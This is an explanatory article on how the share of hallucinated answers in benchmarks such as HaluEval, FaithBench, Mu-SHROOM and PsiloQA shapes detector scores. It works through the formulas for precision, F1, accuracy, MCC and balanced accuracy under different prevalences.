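# Class balance in hallucination benchmarks and its effect on detector evaluation

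## What a hallucination detector does and how it is tested

A large language model's text can be fluent but wrong or unfounded in places, and researchers call those parts hallucinations. A hallucination detector is a program or model that labels or scores an answer as hallucinated or not. Companies place detectors between a language model and its users to block or mark bad answers. Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are collections of answers already correctly labeled as hallucinated or clean (free of hallucinated content). Class balance is the proportion of hallucinated to clean answers in a benchmark. It matters because a detector that flags nearly every answer will do well on a benchmark where nearly every answer is hallucinated, and its score there is weak evidence of how often it would wrongly flag a clean answer.

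### Two senses of "hallucination"

In one common sense, a hallucination is a false claim about the world. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) gives an example from a public log of chatbot conversations. A user asked whether an object falling from 100 metres hits the ground with the same energy it gains when lifted to that height. The model answered no, but the two energies are equal.

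In the other sense, a hallucination is a claim that a given source does not support. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the manual page for a detector in Amazon's Bedrock service, gives a banking example. The source lists a 23.99% charge for paying a credit card bill late. When asked for the card's *transaction* charge, the model answers 23.99%. A detector can catch this error only by checking the answer against the source.

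Friel and Sanyal (2023), in *ChainPoll*, call the two senses open-domain and closed-domain hallucination. Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium* that either can occur without the other, since a claim may be true yet missing from the source, or faithful to a source that is wrong. An assistant that accurately repeats a mistake in a company handbook has hallucinated only in the open-domain sense.

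In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define hallucination more narrowly, as output inconsistent with the model's input or its training data. Under this definition, a false answer that matches the training data is a factual error, not a hallucination. The distinction is reasonable because the two problems call for different remedies, but the definition is awkward to apply. Nobody can search the whole training set of a commercial model, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in.

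The definition used also determines which answers count as clean. AWS offers two settings. The stricter one lowers an answer's score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases, while the other allows both. An answer containing them could therefore pass under one setting and fail under the other.

### Scores, thresholds and units

A detector takes in the answer, usually the question, and the source if there is one. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorts detectors by their access to the model that wrote the answer: black-box detectors use only text, gray-box detectors also use the probabilities the model gave to its words, and white-box detectors use the model's internal activations. Formally, the output is 0 for a truthful answer or 1 for a hallucinated one.

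Most detectors first produce a score, then flag the answer or let it through depending on a chosen threshold. For example, Friel and Sanyal's ChainPoll prompts a language model, typically five times, to judge whether an answer contains hallucinations. The score is the fraction of yes votes, so three out of five gives 0.6. The detector would flag that answer with a threshold of 0.5 but not with one of 0.8. Lowering the threshold catches more hallucinations but also flags more clean answers, so a detector's rates of missed hallucinations and false flags both depend on the threshold.

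Researchers often avoid choosing a score threshold by reporting AUROC, the chance that a random hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a random answer without hallucinations. Using a detector in practice requires a threshold above which answers are flagged.

Detectors differ in whether a high score indicates hallucination or its absence. In OpenHalDet, a high score means a high risk of hallucination. AWS's grounding score is high when the source supports the answer, and the service blocks answers that score below the threshold. Vectara's detector, HHEM, also gives high scores to supported answers. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, 0 indicates hallucination, 1 indicates consistency, and the recommended cut-off is 0.5.

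Benchmarks can label whole answers, sentences, separate factual claims, or spans, meaning the exact words at fault. Span labels are easy to convert into sentence labels. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) count a sentence as hallucinated if any marked span overlaps it, and the same rule extends to whole answers. A label on a whole answer cannot be converted into sentence or span labels because it does not give the location of the error.

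As a result, the hallucinated share grows with the size of the unit of text being labeled. One much-used set consists of 238 short biographies written by a version of GPT-3. *Citation-Enhanced Generation for LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) counts 1,392 non-factual and 516 factual sentences in it, so 73% of the sentences are hallucinated. When *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) combined the sentence labels into labels for whole passages, very few passages were completely correct.

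### The four outcomes

Whole-answer detection remains the most widely studied setting, and its outcomes are the simplest to count. A hallucinated answer is positive, and an answer without hallucinations is negative. The detector either flags or passes each answer, so there are four possible outcomes.

Take a detector that flags 80% of hallucinated answers and 20% of clean ones, and run it on 1,000 answers of which 900 are hallucinated:

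| | Detector flags | Detector passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated (positive) | 720 true positives | 180 false negatives | 900 |
| Clean (negative) | 20 false positives | 80 true negatives | 100 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

With TP, FP, TN and FN for the four counts, the basic rates are:

- **True-positive rate**, also called recall: the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags. TP / (TP + FN) = 720 / 900 = 80%.
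- **False-positive rate**: the share of clean answers that the detector wrongly flags. FP / (FP + TN) = 20 / 100 = 20%.
- **Precision**: the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated. TP / (TP + FP) = 720 / 740 = 97.3%.
- **Prevalence**, written π: the share of hallucinated answers in the test set. (TP + FN) / all answers = 900 / 1,000 = 90%.

The **base rate** measures the same share as prevalence, but where people use the detector rather than in the benchmark. The two can differ because a benchmark's builders can choose its prevalence, while the base rate depends on the model, its users and their questions.

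The true-positive and false-positive rates are each calculated from a single row of the table. Precision is calculated from both rows, so it depends on prevalence as well as on the detector. Someone who saw only the 97.3% precision might conclude that this detector almost never flags a clean answer, when in fact it flags one in five.

Papers often report precision and recall but not the false-positive rate, which a reader can calculate from those two figures and the class counts. Ren and colleagues had annotators label 800 real exchanges between people and chatbots, and 251 were hallucinated. They prompted six open-weight language models to act as detectors. The best by F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was Qwen-3-32B, with a recall of 64.5% and a precision of 63.3%. That works out to 162 hallucinated answers caught and 94 false alarms among the 549 clean answers, a false-positive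 rate of about 17%. Gemma-3-27B had a higher recall, 72.1%, but also a higher false-positive rate, about 28%. The 80%/20% detector is therefore somewhat better than these two, but not wildly unrealistic.

False alarms are also harmful. *FACTUM* (2026), a study of detectors for false citations, describes one high-recall method that wrongly flagged enough correct citations to undermine users' trust. A person who checks a dozen flagged answers and finds nothing wrong will probably stop checking.

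Some papers instead treat factual answers as the positive class. *PerHalluEval* (Hosseini, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), a Persian benchmark, defines a true positive as a factual answer that the detector accepts, and a false positive as a hallucinated answer that it accepts. Under this convention, the detector in the table has 80 true positives and 180 false positives, so its precision is 80 / 260, or 31%, rather than the 97% calculated above.

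Hosseini and colleagues report recall separately for each class. On question answering, Claude Sonnet 4 recognised 81.3% of hallucinated answers and accepted 47.1% of factual ones, so with hallucination as the positive class, its true-positive rate is 81.3% and its false-positive rate is 52.9%. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) tests a detector that looks for disagreement among repeated answers, and gives separate results for finding non-factual sentences and for finding factual ones. Papers can differ in which class they call positive, so this is worth checking before comparing their precision figures.

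### Testing models and testing detectors

"Hallucination benchmark" can also mean a test of how often a language model hallucinates, such as HalluLens. In one HalluLens task, the model answers short questions drawn from Wikipedia, and Bang and colleagues record how often it declines to answer and how often it is wrong when it does answer. GPT-4o declined to answer 4.1% of the questions and got 45.2% of the rest wrong.

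A test of a model does not need a set of hallucination-free answers, because it consists of questions and the model supplies the answers. The test can be fair even if every question is designed to induce a hallucination. Another HalluLens task, for example, asks about animals and brands that do not exist, and the model should either say so or decline to answer.

In a detector test, by contrast, the answers are the test items. Ren and colleagues describe the usual test set, in which each item has a question, an answer and a correct label, and both hallucinated and non-hallucinated items are included. Without the non-hallucinated items, the bottom row of the outcome table would be empty and the false-positive rate could not be calculated.

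Reusing the output of a model test to test detectors causes problems. Mistral-7B-Instruct treated the invented animals and brands as real 86% of the time. A detector benchmark made from those answers would have a hallucination prevalence of about 86%, and most of the other answers would be some version of "I don't know of any such thing", which a detector could recognise from the wording alone. Li and colleagues avoid this by excluding abstentions when they score detectors. Their scores therefore do not cover how a detector handles refusals, which will be common when it is in use.

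### Too few clean answers, or the wrong kind

The first of that hypothetical benchmark's two faults is that it has too few clean answers. In the 1,000-answer test above, the true-positive rate is estimated from 900 hallucinated answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 82%. The false-positive rate is estimated from 100 clean answers, and its interval runs from about 13% to 29%. If the benchmark had only 100 answers with the same mix, ten would be clean, and two false alarms among those ten would be compatible with a true false-positive rate anywhere between 6% and 51%.

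When one class is scarce, a useless detector can also have high accuracy. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of the field, gives the standard example, in which 90 of 100 samples are positive and a detector that labels everything positive is 90% accurate. The 80%/20% detector would be only 80% accurate on the same samples, even though it can tell the classes apart. One summarisation set within SHAM-Bench is similarly imbalanced, with hallucinations in 91% of its answers.

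The other fault is that the clean answers differ from the hallucinated ones in more than accuracy, and it can occur at any prevalence. HaluEval, a widely used benchmark, is half hallucinated and half clean, but its hallucinated answers are plausible falsehoods that its builders instructed ChatGPT to write, and they differ in style from the clean answers. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained a classifier that reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval. On benchmarks of organic hallucinations, the errors models make while answering normally, the same approach reached only 66% to 69%.

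In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) used a crude measure of text similarity, without access to the model's internal workings. On a sample of 250 hallucinated and 250 clean HaluEval answers, its AUROC was 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On two collections in which models had answered freely, it was about 0.5.

A low false-positive rate on HaluEval is therefore weak evidence that a detector will raise few false alarms in actual use, where the same model writes both good and bad answers in the same style. Adding ten thousand more hallucination-free answers of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval but would not fix this problem.

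## Why benchmarks contain few answers without hallucinations

People build a detector benchmark by collecting questions, having language models answer them, choosing which answers to keep, filtering out unusable ones and labelling the rest. Each step can reduce the number of answers without hallucinations. Few builders set out to exclude these answers, but they sometimes lose them by accident and sometimes leave them out to spend their labelling budget on errors.

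### Questions and models

Hard questions and weak models produce few answers without hallucinations. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina et al., 2025) describes PsiloQA, a set of about 70,000 answers in 14 languages. GPT-4o read Wikipedia passages and wrote an easy, a medium and a hard question about each. Other models, mostly with fewer than ten billion parameters, then answered without seeing the passage. When asked when the American lithographer Lillian Richter was born, one model answered 1932, but the passage gives 1915. This is a sensible way to cheaply collect errors that models make on their own, but a small model has little chance of knowing such facts, so most of its answers will be wrong even before any selection.

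TRIVIA+ gives a rough idea of how much the questions affect the share of hallucinated answers. Chen and colleagues built the benchmark with questions and source texts from five existing datasets, and used the same three models and selection rule for all of them. The share was 14% for questions about COVID-19 and 50% for DROP, a dataset that requires reasoning over paragraphs. DROP supplies 1,339 of the 3,224 answers. Without it, the hallucinated share of TRIVIA+ would fall from 35% to about 24%.

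The choice of model matters about as much. In TRIVIA+, a large commercial model hallucinated in 18% of its answers, while two smaller open models, Gemma-7b and Mixtral-8x7B, did so in 41% and 43%.

Some source texts are also designed to cause hallucinations. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) drew on a public leaderboard of summaries run by the company Vectara. Some of the leaderboard's source passages combine facts about two unrelated people in the same profession, to induce models to confuse them. Such passages are useful for comparing models, but they make summaries without hallucinations rarer than they would be for ordinary documents.

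### Choosing which answers to label

The most direct selection for hallucinations was in Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition in marking the hallucinated spans of answers in 14 languages. The organisers, Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025), explain in *SemEval-2025 Task 3* that they read 200 Wikipedia pages for most languages and wrote one factual question per page. They generated several answers to each question by varying the models' sampling settings, then picked one by hand for annotation. It had to be fluent and relevant, and to appear "to contain hallucinations or data worth annotating". "Data worth annotating" could include answers without hallucinations, but only "a handful" were selected, a bias the organisers said they expected.

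In at least some languages, the organisers had answers without factual errors to choose from. They also checked random samples of 100 outputs in each of nine languages, and found factual errors in 46 of the Basque outputs, 57 of the French and 97 of the Arabic. Few of the error-free outputs were kept because the organisers picked one answer out of several for each question. If each answer had an independent 57% chance of being wrong, as in the French sample, at least one of four would be wrong 97% of the time. Errors tend to occur together in answers to the same question, so the real figure is lower, but an organiser looking for a hallucination would usually have found one.

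The result was very different in SHROOM, a competition that much the same team had run a year earlier, where most outputs were labelled "not hallucinated" (59% in one track and 63% in the other). Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 6*, collected 4,000 outputs from systems that translate, paraphrase or write definitions. They also preferred fluent outputs, but they drew some of the translations from several levels of an automatic quality score, and five annotators voted on each output.

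The organisers tried to provoke hallucinations in the paraphrases. For one group, they generated 50 versions of each sentence and kept the one least similar to the original. For another, they asked for longer output. The paraphrases still included few that annotators agreed were hallucinated. The two competitions used different tasks and models, so selection cannot explain the whole difference, but it probably explains why Mu-SHROOM has almost no answers without hallucinations, rather than a minority of them.

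Chen and colleagues first put their questions to the commercial model and compared its answers with reference answers using ROUGE, a measure of overlapping wording. They kept the questions where the score was below 0.1, had the two other models answer those as well, and sent the results to annotators. Low overlap is a weak sign of error, since "8" and "eight" share no words. More than four in five of the commercial model's selected answers contained no hallucinations, and TRIVIA+ as a whole has 2,101 answers without hallucinations and 1,123 with them.

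The filter may still have changed which errors were included. An answer that repeats the reference but changes one detail has high overlap, so the filter tends to exclude it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk but show that detectors' AUROC differs by at most about 0.05 between answers scoring below 0.01 and answers scoring from 0.01 to 0.1. This is not very reassuring, because both groups are below the cut-off, so the comparison cannot show how detectors would do on the answers that the filter excluded. Those include correct answers worded like the reference, which are the most ordinary kind of clean answer.

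FaithBench ran five detectors, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, on summaries by ten models, and called a summary "challenging" if the detectors disagreed about it. It kept 115 source passages for which at least seven of the ten summaries were challenging. Removing noisy passages left 66, with 660 summaries.

This rule excludes both obvious hallucinations and obviously clean summaries. Averaged over the ten models, only about 23% of the remaining summaries were fully consistent with their passages. Most of these consistent summaries had probably been flagged by at least one of the five detectors, since otherwise they would not have counted as challenging. A false-positive rate measured on FaithBench therefore probably overstates the rate on everyday summaries. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings of models and detectors hold only for challenging samples.

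### Filtering and labelling

Benchmark builders often discard refusals, which contain no hallucinations by most definitions. To label PsiloQA, GPT-4o compared each answer with the passage and a reference answer, and tagged any inconsistent words. It was told to copy refusals unchanged, so "I don't know" would have counted as an answer without hallucinations. Rykov and colleagues then removed 6,575 samples that had refusals, subjective questions, questions that make no sense without the passage, or faulty annotations. Even if all of these had been refusals, restoring them would raise the share of answers without hallucinations only from 20% to 27%. The difficulty of PsiloQA's questions lowers that share far more than the filter does.

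One of the filter's rules discards cases in which GPT-4o "generated empty spans". This more likely refers to pairs of tags with nothing between them than to answers without hallucinations, since those answers have no tags and about 14,000 of them are still in the set.

Labelling whole answers also means that few long answers are free of hallucinations, because a single unsupported detail makes the whole answer count as hallucinated. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a three-sentence answer about the Battle of Gettysburg counts as hallucinated only because its figure of 50,000 casualties is not in the source. If each sentence had an independent 10% chance of containing an error, 27% of three-sentence answers and 65% of ten-sentence answers would be hallucinated.

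The share of answers counted as hallucinated can depend heavily on how borderline cases are treated. FaithBench's annotators could label text in a summary "unwanted", "questionable" or "benign". Benign text is not supported by the source, but a reader would probably accept it. About 56% of the summaries are hallucinated if only unwanted text counts, 67% if questionable text also counts, and 77% if all three count. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which often added benign text, the share rises from 49% under the first count to 84% under the last.

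Annotators also make mistakes. Huang and Lane used GPT-5-mini to look for hallucinated spans in several human-labelled datasets, and it missed 2,524 of the 10,066 spans annotators had marked. They then used GPT-5.4 to classify the misses, and it attributed 64% to labelling errors. No expert checked these classifications, and GPT-5.4 may have attributed too many of another model's misses to the labels. If the classifications are correct, about one in six marked spans is not a clear hallucination, and some answers labelled as hallucinated contain no hallucinations.

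### The resulting shares

The table below gives the hallucinated share of several datasets, by answer and by word. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Dataset | Hallucinated answers | Hallucinated words | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, summaries | – | 3.0% | Huang and Lane |
| RAGTruth, question answering | 29.1% | 4.1% | Chen and colleagues; Huang and Lane |
| TRIVIA+ | 34.8% | – | Chen and colleagues |
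| SHROOM, two tracks | 37% and 41% | – | Mickus and colleagues |
| Dolly (NC) | 44.5% | – | Chen and colleagues |
| HaluEval, question answering | 50% | – | Chen and colleagues |
| FaithBench, unwanted or questionable | 67% | 15.4% | Bao and colleagues; Huang and Lane |
| PsiloQA, all languages | 80% | – | Rykov and colleagues |
| Zhou, summaries | 91% | 46.6% | Huang and Lane |
| Mu-SHROOM | all but "a handful" | 32.6% (English) | Vázquez and colleagues; Huang and Lane |

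RAGTruth contains nearly 18,000 human-labelled responses that six models wrote from source material. Dolly (NC) is a small set of answers by seven models to web-search questions. The Zhou set, from 2021, contains summaries and translations, and the summaries come from systems that predate today's large language models.

The word-level figures come from SHAM-Bench, in which Huang and Lane combined 6,461 test answers from six existing human-labelled datasets. The answers cover six tasks, including summarisation, translation and biography. Huang and Lane converted everything to one format, with a question, a context, a response and a list of hallucinated spans, and used GPT-5 to retrieve a context for answers that had none. They did not recheck the original labels. Summaries make up 56% of the collection and RAGTruth supplies 41%, so an average over all the answers would mostly describe summaries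 and RAGTruth answers.

The share of hallucinated answers in a test split can differ from the share in the whole dataset. Chen and colleagues list 29.1% for RAGTruth's question answering, but their detector scores imply a much lower share in the part they used for testing. Their fine-tuned detector had a recall of 70.0%, a precision of 64.4% and an accuracy of 87.4%. For every 100 hallucinated answers, it therefore caught 70, missed 30 and raised about 39 false alarms, for a total of 69 mistakes. It was wrong on 12.6% of all answers, so about 18% of them (12.6 / 0.69) were hallucinated. Their other detectors' scores give nearly the same result. Readers therefore need the prevalence of the test split, rather than that of the whole dataset, to interpret a score.

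Sources also disagree about PsiloQA. Huang and Lane say that 96% of its training examples contain hallucinations. Rykov and colleagues count about 14,000 samples without a hallucinated span out of about 70,000, so about 80% contain hallucinations. Huang and Lane were most likely describing only the English part, since the PsiloQA detector they tested was trained only on English examples.

The sample counts are consistent with this explanation. English accounts for nearly 23,000 samples, and if 4% of those were clean, about 28% of the samples in other languages would have to be clean to bring the total to 14,000 clean samples. The number of marked spans per answer is also consistent with it, averaging between 1.29 and 2.41 for the English-language models but only between 0.83 and 1.60 for the others. The model with the 0.83 average answers in Finnish, and at least 17% of its answers must have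 no marked span. This evidence does not prove the explanation, because an average above one span is weak evidence of how many answers have none. Until someone publishes a count by language, 80% is the safer figure for the whole set, and 96% is best read as a figure for English.

### Clean words in hallucinated answers

Most answers in a dataset can contain a hallucination even when most of the words are clean. In Zhou's summaries, 91% of the answers contain a hallucination, but slightly more than half of the words are clean. In the English part of Mu-SHROOM, nearly every answer contains a hallucination, but two-thirds of the words are clean.

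The share of hallucinated words also varies widely within summarization. The average summary has about 20 words in the Zhou benchmark, nine or ten of them hallucinated, and 124 words in RAGTruth, three or four of them hallucinated. Huang and Lane suggest that differences in models and annotation guidelines both contribute to this gap.

In Mu-SHROOM, 33% of words are hallucinated, and almost all of the remaining clean words are in answers that also contain a hallucination. These clean words help test whether a detector marks the right part of a bad answer, but they are poor evidence of whether it would mark nothing in an answer that has no hallucinations.

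### The case for enrichment

The main argument for enrichment, which means deliberately raising the share of hallucinated answers, is that human annotation is expensive. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators, but a single annotator was right only about 77% of the time, so they collected up to six labels per sentence. FaithBench used mostly specialist annotators and had at least two of them read each summary. Bao and colleagues argue that asking such people to label cases that software can already decide wastes their time.

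Labelling answers with a model is far cheaper than paying people to do it. Rykov and colleagues put the cost of labelling PsiloQA with GPT-4o at $535, under a cent per answer. They estimate that human labels for RAGTruth's question answering cost about $3,000, or 50 cents per answer. That estimate is probably too low, because two people read each answer at $25 an hour, and $3,000 would pay for only about 36 seconds per reading.

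When hallucinations are rare, a fixed labeling budget may yield too few of them to measure a detector's true-positive rate precisely. Suppose a team can afford to label 1,000 answers from a model that hallucinates in 5% of them. A random sample would contain about 50 hallucinated answers. If a detector caught 40 of those, the 95% confidence interval for its true-positive rate would run from 67% to 89%. If it caught 400 of 500, the interval would run from 76% to 83%.

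The same reasoning sets a limit on enrichment, because each extra hallucinated answer takes the place of a clean one. If TPR and FPR are the detector's true-positive and false-positive rates, and a share π of N labelled answers is hallucinated, the variances of the two estimates are:

- for the true-positive rate, TPR(1 − TPR) / (πN)
- for the false-positive rate, FPR(1 − FPR) / ((1 − π)N)

The sum of the variances of the estimated TPR and FPR is smallest when π / (1 − π) equals the square root of TPR(1 − TPR) / FPR(1 − FPR), where π is the share of answers that are hallucinated. For a detector that flags 80% of hallucinated answers and 20% of clean ones, the best π is 50%. If it flags only 5% of clean answers, the best π is about 65%. The cost argument can therefore justify a set like TRIVIA+ or HaluEval, and perhaps FaithBench, but not one in which 91% of answers are hallucinated.

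It also assumes that errors are rare, which was not true of the models in Mu-SHROOM. Of the 100 random Arabic outputs, 97 had factual errors, so a team with a limited budget should have looked for clean answers instead. The assumption is much more plausible for strong models. TRIVIA+'s commercial model hallucinated in only 18% of its answers, even after a filter that favoured errors, and the pressure to enrich datasets with errors will presumably grow as models improve.

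Enrichment would do little harm to the two rates if builders could sample at random within the hallucinated answers and within the clean ones. That would be a pure label shift, which changes the prevalence of hallucinations but not the kinds of answer in each class. But sampling this way requires labels, which builders are trying to save money on, so they rely on cheaper signals such as word overlap, disagreement among detectors or an organiser's first impression. These signals also affect which kinds of answer get in. In Mu-SHROOM, for example, errors too subtle for the organisers to notice during selection were less likely to reach the annotators, and clean answers were most likely to be selected if they looked wrong.

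## How the share of hallucinated answers changes each score

Adding more clean answers like those already in a benchmark causes a label shift. Prevalence, the share of answers that are hallucinated, falls, but a detector with a fixed threshold keeps the same true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR), apart from sampling noise. Many reported scores still change.

*Mind your prevalence!* (Guesné, Hanser and colleagues, 2024) is about models that predict the biological activity of chemicals, but its starting point applies to any detector. TPR, FPR, the prevalence π and the number of test items together determine all four cells of the outcome table. Any score calculated from that table can therefore be written in terms of TPR, FPR and π, which separates the effect of the detector (TPR and FPR) from that of the benchmark (π).

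### Precision, accuracy and F1

Out of N answers, πN are hallucinated, and the detector flags πN·TPR of them. The other (1 − π)N are clean, and it flags (1 − π)N·FPR of those. Precision is the first group of flags divided by all flags, and N cancels:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

Accuracy is the share of answers that the detector gets right, so it is an average of the two classes' success rates, weighted by their sizes:

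accuracy = π·TPR + (1 − π)(1 − FPR)

F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). The denominator is the number of flagged answers plus the number of hallucinated answers, which gives:

F1 = 2π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR + π)

Dividing the top and bottom by π shows what prevalence does:

F1 = 2·TPR / (1 + TPR + FPR·(1 − π)/π)

The false-positive rate is multiplied by the ratio of clean to hallucinated answers, which is 1/9 when 90% of answers are hallucinated and 19 when 5% are. The same false-positive rate therefore counts 171 times as much in the second case.

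For the detector that flags 80% of hallucinated answers and 20% of clean ones, the formulas give:

| Score | π = 90% | π = 50% | π = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| F1 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Accuracy stays the same here only because this detector is right 80% of the time on both classes. For a classifier that does better on one class than on the other, accuracy would change with the class balance. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) lists accuracy among the measures that do not change between a balanced and an imbalanced set, but the classifier in its much-cited example is also right equally often on both classes, 60% of the time.

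At 90% prevalence, false alarms barely affect F1. The detector's F1 would be 0.89 if it never flagged a clean answer and 0.84 if it flagged every clean answer. At 5% prevalence, the corresponding scores would be 0.89 and 0.08.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) checks the precision formula on financial data. The detector scans stock-index futures prices for sudden moves and infers that an official economic announcement has just come out. Records of the real announcements show which detections are correct. The detector was run on three sets of time windows, of which 100%, 82% and 10.5% contained a real announcement. Its precision was 100%, 91% and 18%, respectively. The formula predicts 17.7% for the third set, whereas averaging the first two precision figures gives about 95%.

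That match looks slightly better than it should because Huang and colleagues put each set's own true-positive rate into the formula. Their counts imply that this rate fell from 90% in the first set to 66% in the third, so the change was not a pure label shift. With the first set's 90%, the formula would have predicted a precision of about 23%, which is still far closer to the actual precision than 95%.

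### The always-flag baseline

A detector that calls every answer hallucinated has a TPR and an FPR of 1. Its precision and accuracy both equal π, and its F1 is 2π / (1 + π). Its F1 is therefore 0.095 at 5% prevalence, 0.667 at 50% and 0.947 at 90%. At 90%, it scores higher than the detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, whose F1 is 0.88, even though it doesn't distinguish hallucinated answers from others.

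Comparing the two F1 formulas shows that always flagging wins whenever

π > (TPR − FPR) / (1 − FPR)

For the 80%/20% detector, the break-even prevalence is 75%. PsiloQA as a whole (80%) and Zhou's summaries (91%) are both above that. Weaker detectors fall below the baseline of flagging every answer at a lower prevalence. Qwen-3-32B had a TPR of 64.5% and an FPR of about 17% in Ren and colleagues' test, which puts its break-even prevalence at 57%. In that test set, 31% of answers were hallucinated, and its F1 was 0.64, compared with 0.48 for the baseline. With the same two rates at 90% prevalence, its F1 would be 0.78, compared with 0.95 for the baseline.

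Published results include a detector that comes close to always flagging. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several automatic measures of hallucination with human labels. One test set, Begin, contains replies from dialogue systems that were supposed to stick to a given text. In its Begin CMU part, the consistency evaluator from the UniEval software suite flagged 2,949 of 2,950 replies. Its weighted F1 was 0.75, only slightly below the 0.77 of Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue.

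Weighted F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one with hallucinated answers as the positive class and one with clean answers, weighted by class size. At prevalence π, a detector that flags every answer scores 2π² / (1 + π), because its F1 on the clean class is zero. The evaluator flagged nearly everything, so its accuracy of 0.83 must be close to the prevalence. Putting 0.83 into the formula gives 0.75, so the evaluator's entire score comes from the prevalence. Kulkarni and colleagues compared weighted F1 with a random baseline of 0.50 to 0.56, which made 0.75 and 0.77 look much better than they were.

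In another part, Begin TC, about 82% of the replies were hallucinated. The same evaluator flagged 3,804 of the 3,805 replies and had a weighted F1 of 0.74. GPT-4o-mini, prompted to act as a judge, scored lower, at 0.71. It flagged 1,993 replies and classified about 67% of all replies correctly. These figures imply that it caught roughly 62% of hallucinated replies and wrongly flagged roughly 9% of clean ones. Weighted F1 therefore ranked the evaluator that flagged nearly every reply above the judge, although only the judge showed any real ability to distinguish hallucinated replies from clean ones.

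Kulkarni and colleagues noticed the evaluator's behaviour and called its apparent success a mirage. They attributed the behaviour to the evaluator being poor at recognising hallucination, but their choice of thresholds probably contributed. For measures with a continuous score, they used the threshold that gave the highest weighted F1, and at 83% prevalence a weak detector can get its highest weighted F1 by flagging everything. On Begin CMU, a text-similarity measure and an ensemble of several measures also flagged all but a few replies. The choice of thresholds cannot fully explain these results, because another measure, Q² NLI, had a weighted F1 of 0.40 on the same replies and could have nearly doubled it by flagging them all.

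### When prevalence reverses a ranking

The prevalence of hallucinated answers can determine which of two detectors has the higher F1. Suppose detector A catches 95% of hallucinated answers but wrongly flags 60% of clean ones, while detector B catches 75% and wrongly flags 5%. A has the higher F1 at 90% prevalence (0.94 against 0.85), but B does at 10% (0.68 against 0.26). They tie at about 67%, which is also FaithBench's prevalence when questionable text counts as hallucinated.

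A can be the right choice where a missed hallucination could do serious harm, as in medical advice. But A leads at 90% prevalence because few answers are clean, not because the score accounts for the harm each type of error does. A's F1 there is also slightly below the always-flag baseline's, so choosing by F1 alone would mean flagging every answer instead of using A.

The ranking of A and B by accuracy also reverses, at a prevalence of about 73%. The ranking by precision stays the same. At a given prevalence, a detector's precision depends only on its ratio of TPR to FPR, which is about 1.6 for A and 15 for B, so B has the higher precision at every prevalence between 0 and 100%. However, precision does not account for the hallucinations that a detector misses.

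### Balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation

Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the success rates on the two classes:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

The formula for balanced accuracy does not contain π, the share of hallucinated answers, so a label shift leaves the score unchanged. Guesné and colleagues show that it equals the accuracy the detector would have on a set where half the answers are hallucinated. Any detector that ignores the answers, including the always-flag baseline, scores 0.5.

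*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) uses this property to test any score by multiplying all the counts for one class by the same number and checking whether the score changes. In the 1,000-answer example, the 100 clean answers consist of 20 false alarms and 80 correct passes. Multiplying both counts by nine gives 180 false alarms and 720 correct passes. The false-positive rate stays at 20% and balanced accuracy at 0.80, but precision falls from 97% to 80%.

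Accuracy and weighted F1 also fail the test, and so does macro F1, the unweighted average of the two classes' F1 scores. Opitz quotes several papers that chose macro F1 because their classes were imbalanced, yet in this example it rises from 0.66 to 0.80 although the detector hasn't changed. Macro F1 is still better than ordinary F1 for a mostly hallucinated benchmark. At 90% prevalence, the always-flag baseline has a macro F1 of only 0.47, because its F1 on the clean class is zero.

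The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the true labels and the detector's decisions. It runs from −1, when every decision is wrong, to 1, when every decision is right. If q is the share of all answers that the detector flags, π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR, then:

MCC = (TPR − FPR) · √[π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))]

The first factor depends only on the detector, but the second changes with prevalence. For the 80%/20% detector, MCC is 0.41 at 90% prevalence, 0.60 at 50% and 0.31 at 5%. MCC is undefined for the always-flag baseline because the formula's denominator is zero when every decision is the same (*The Dutch Draw*, 2022).

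The scores of detectors A and B show how the measures differ:

| Score | A, π = 90% | B, π = 90% | A, π = 10% | B, π = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| MCC | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

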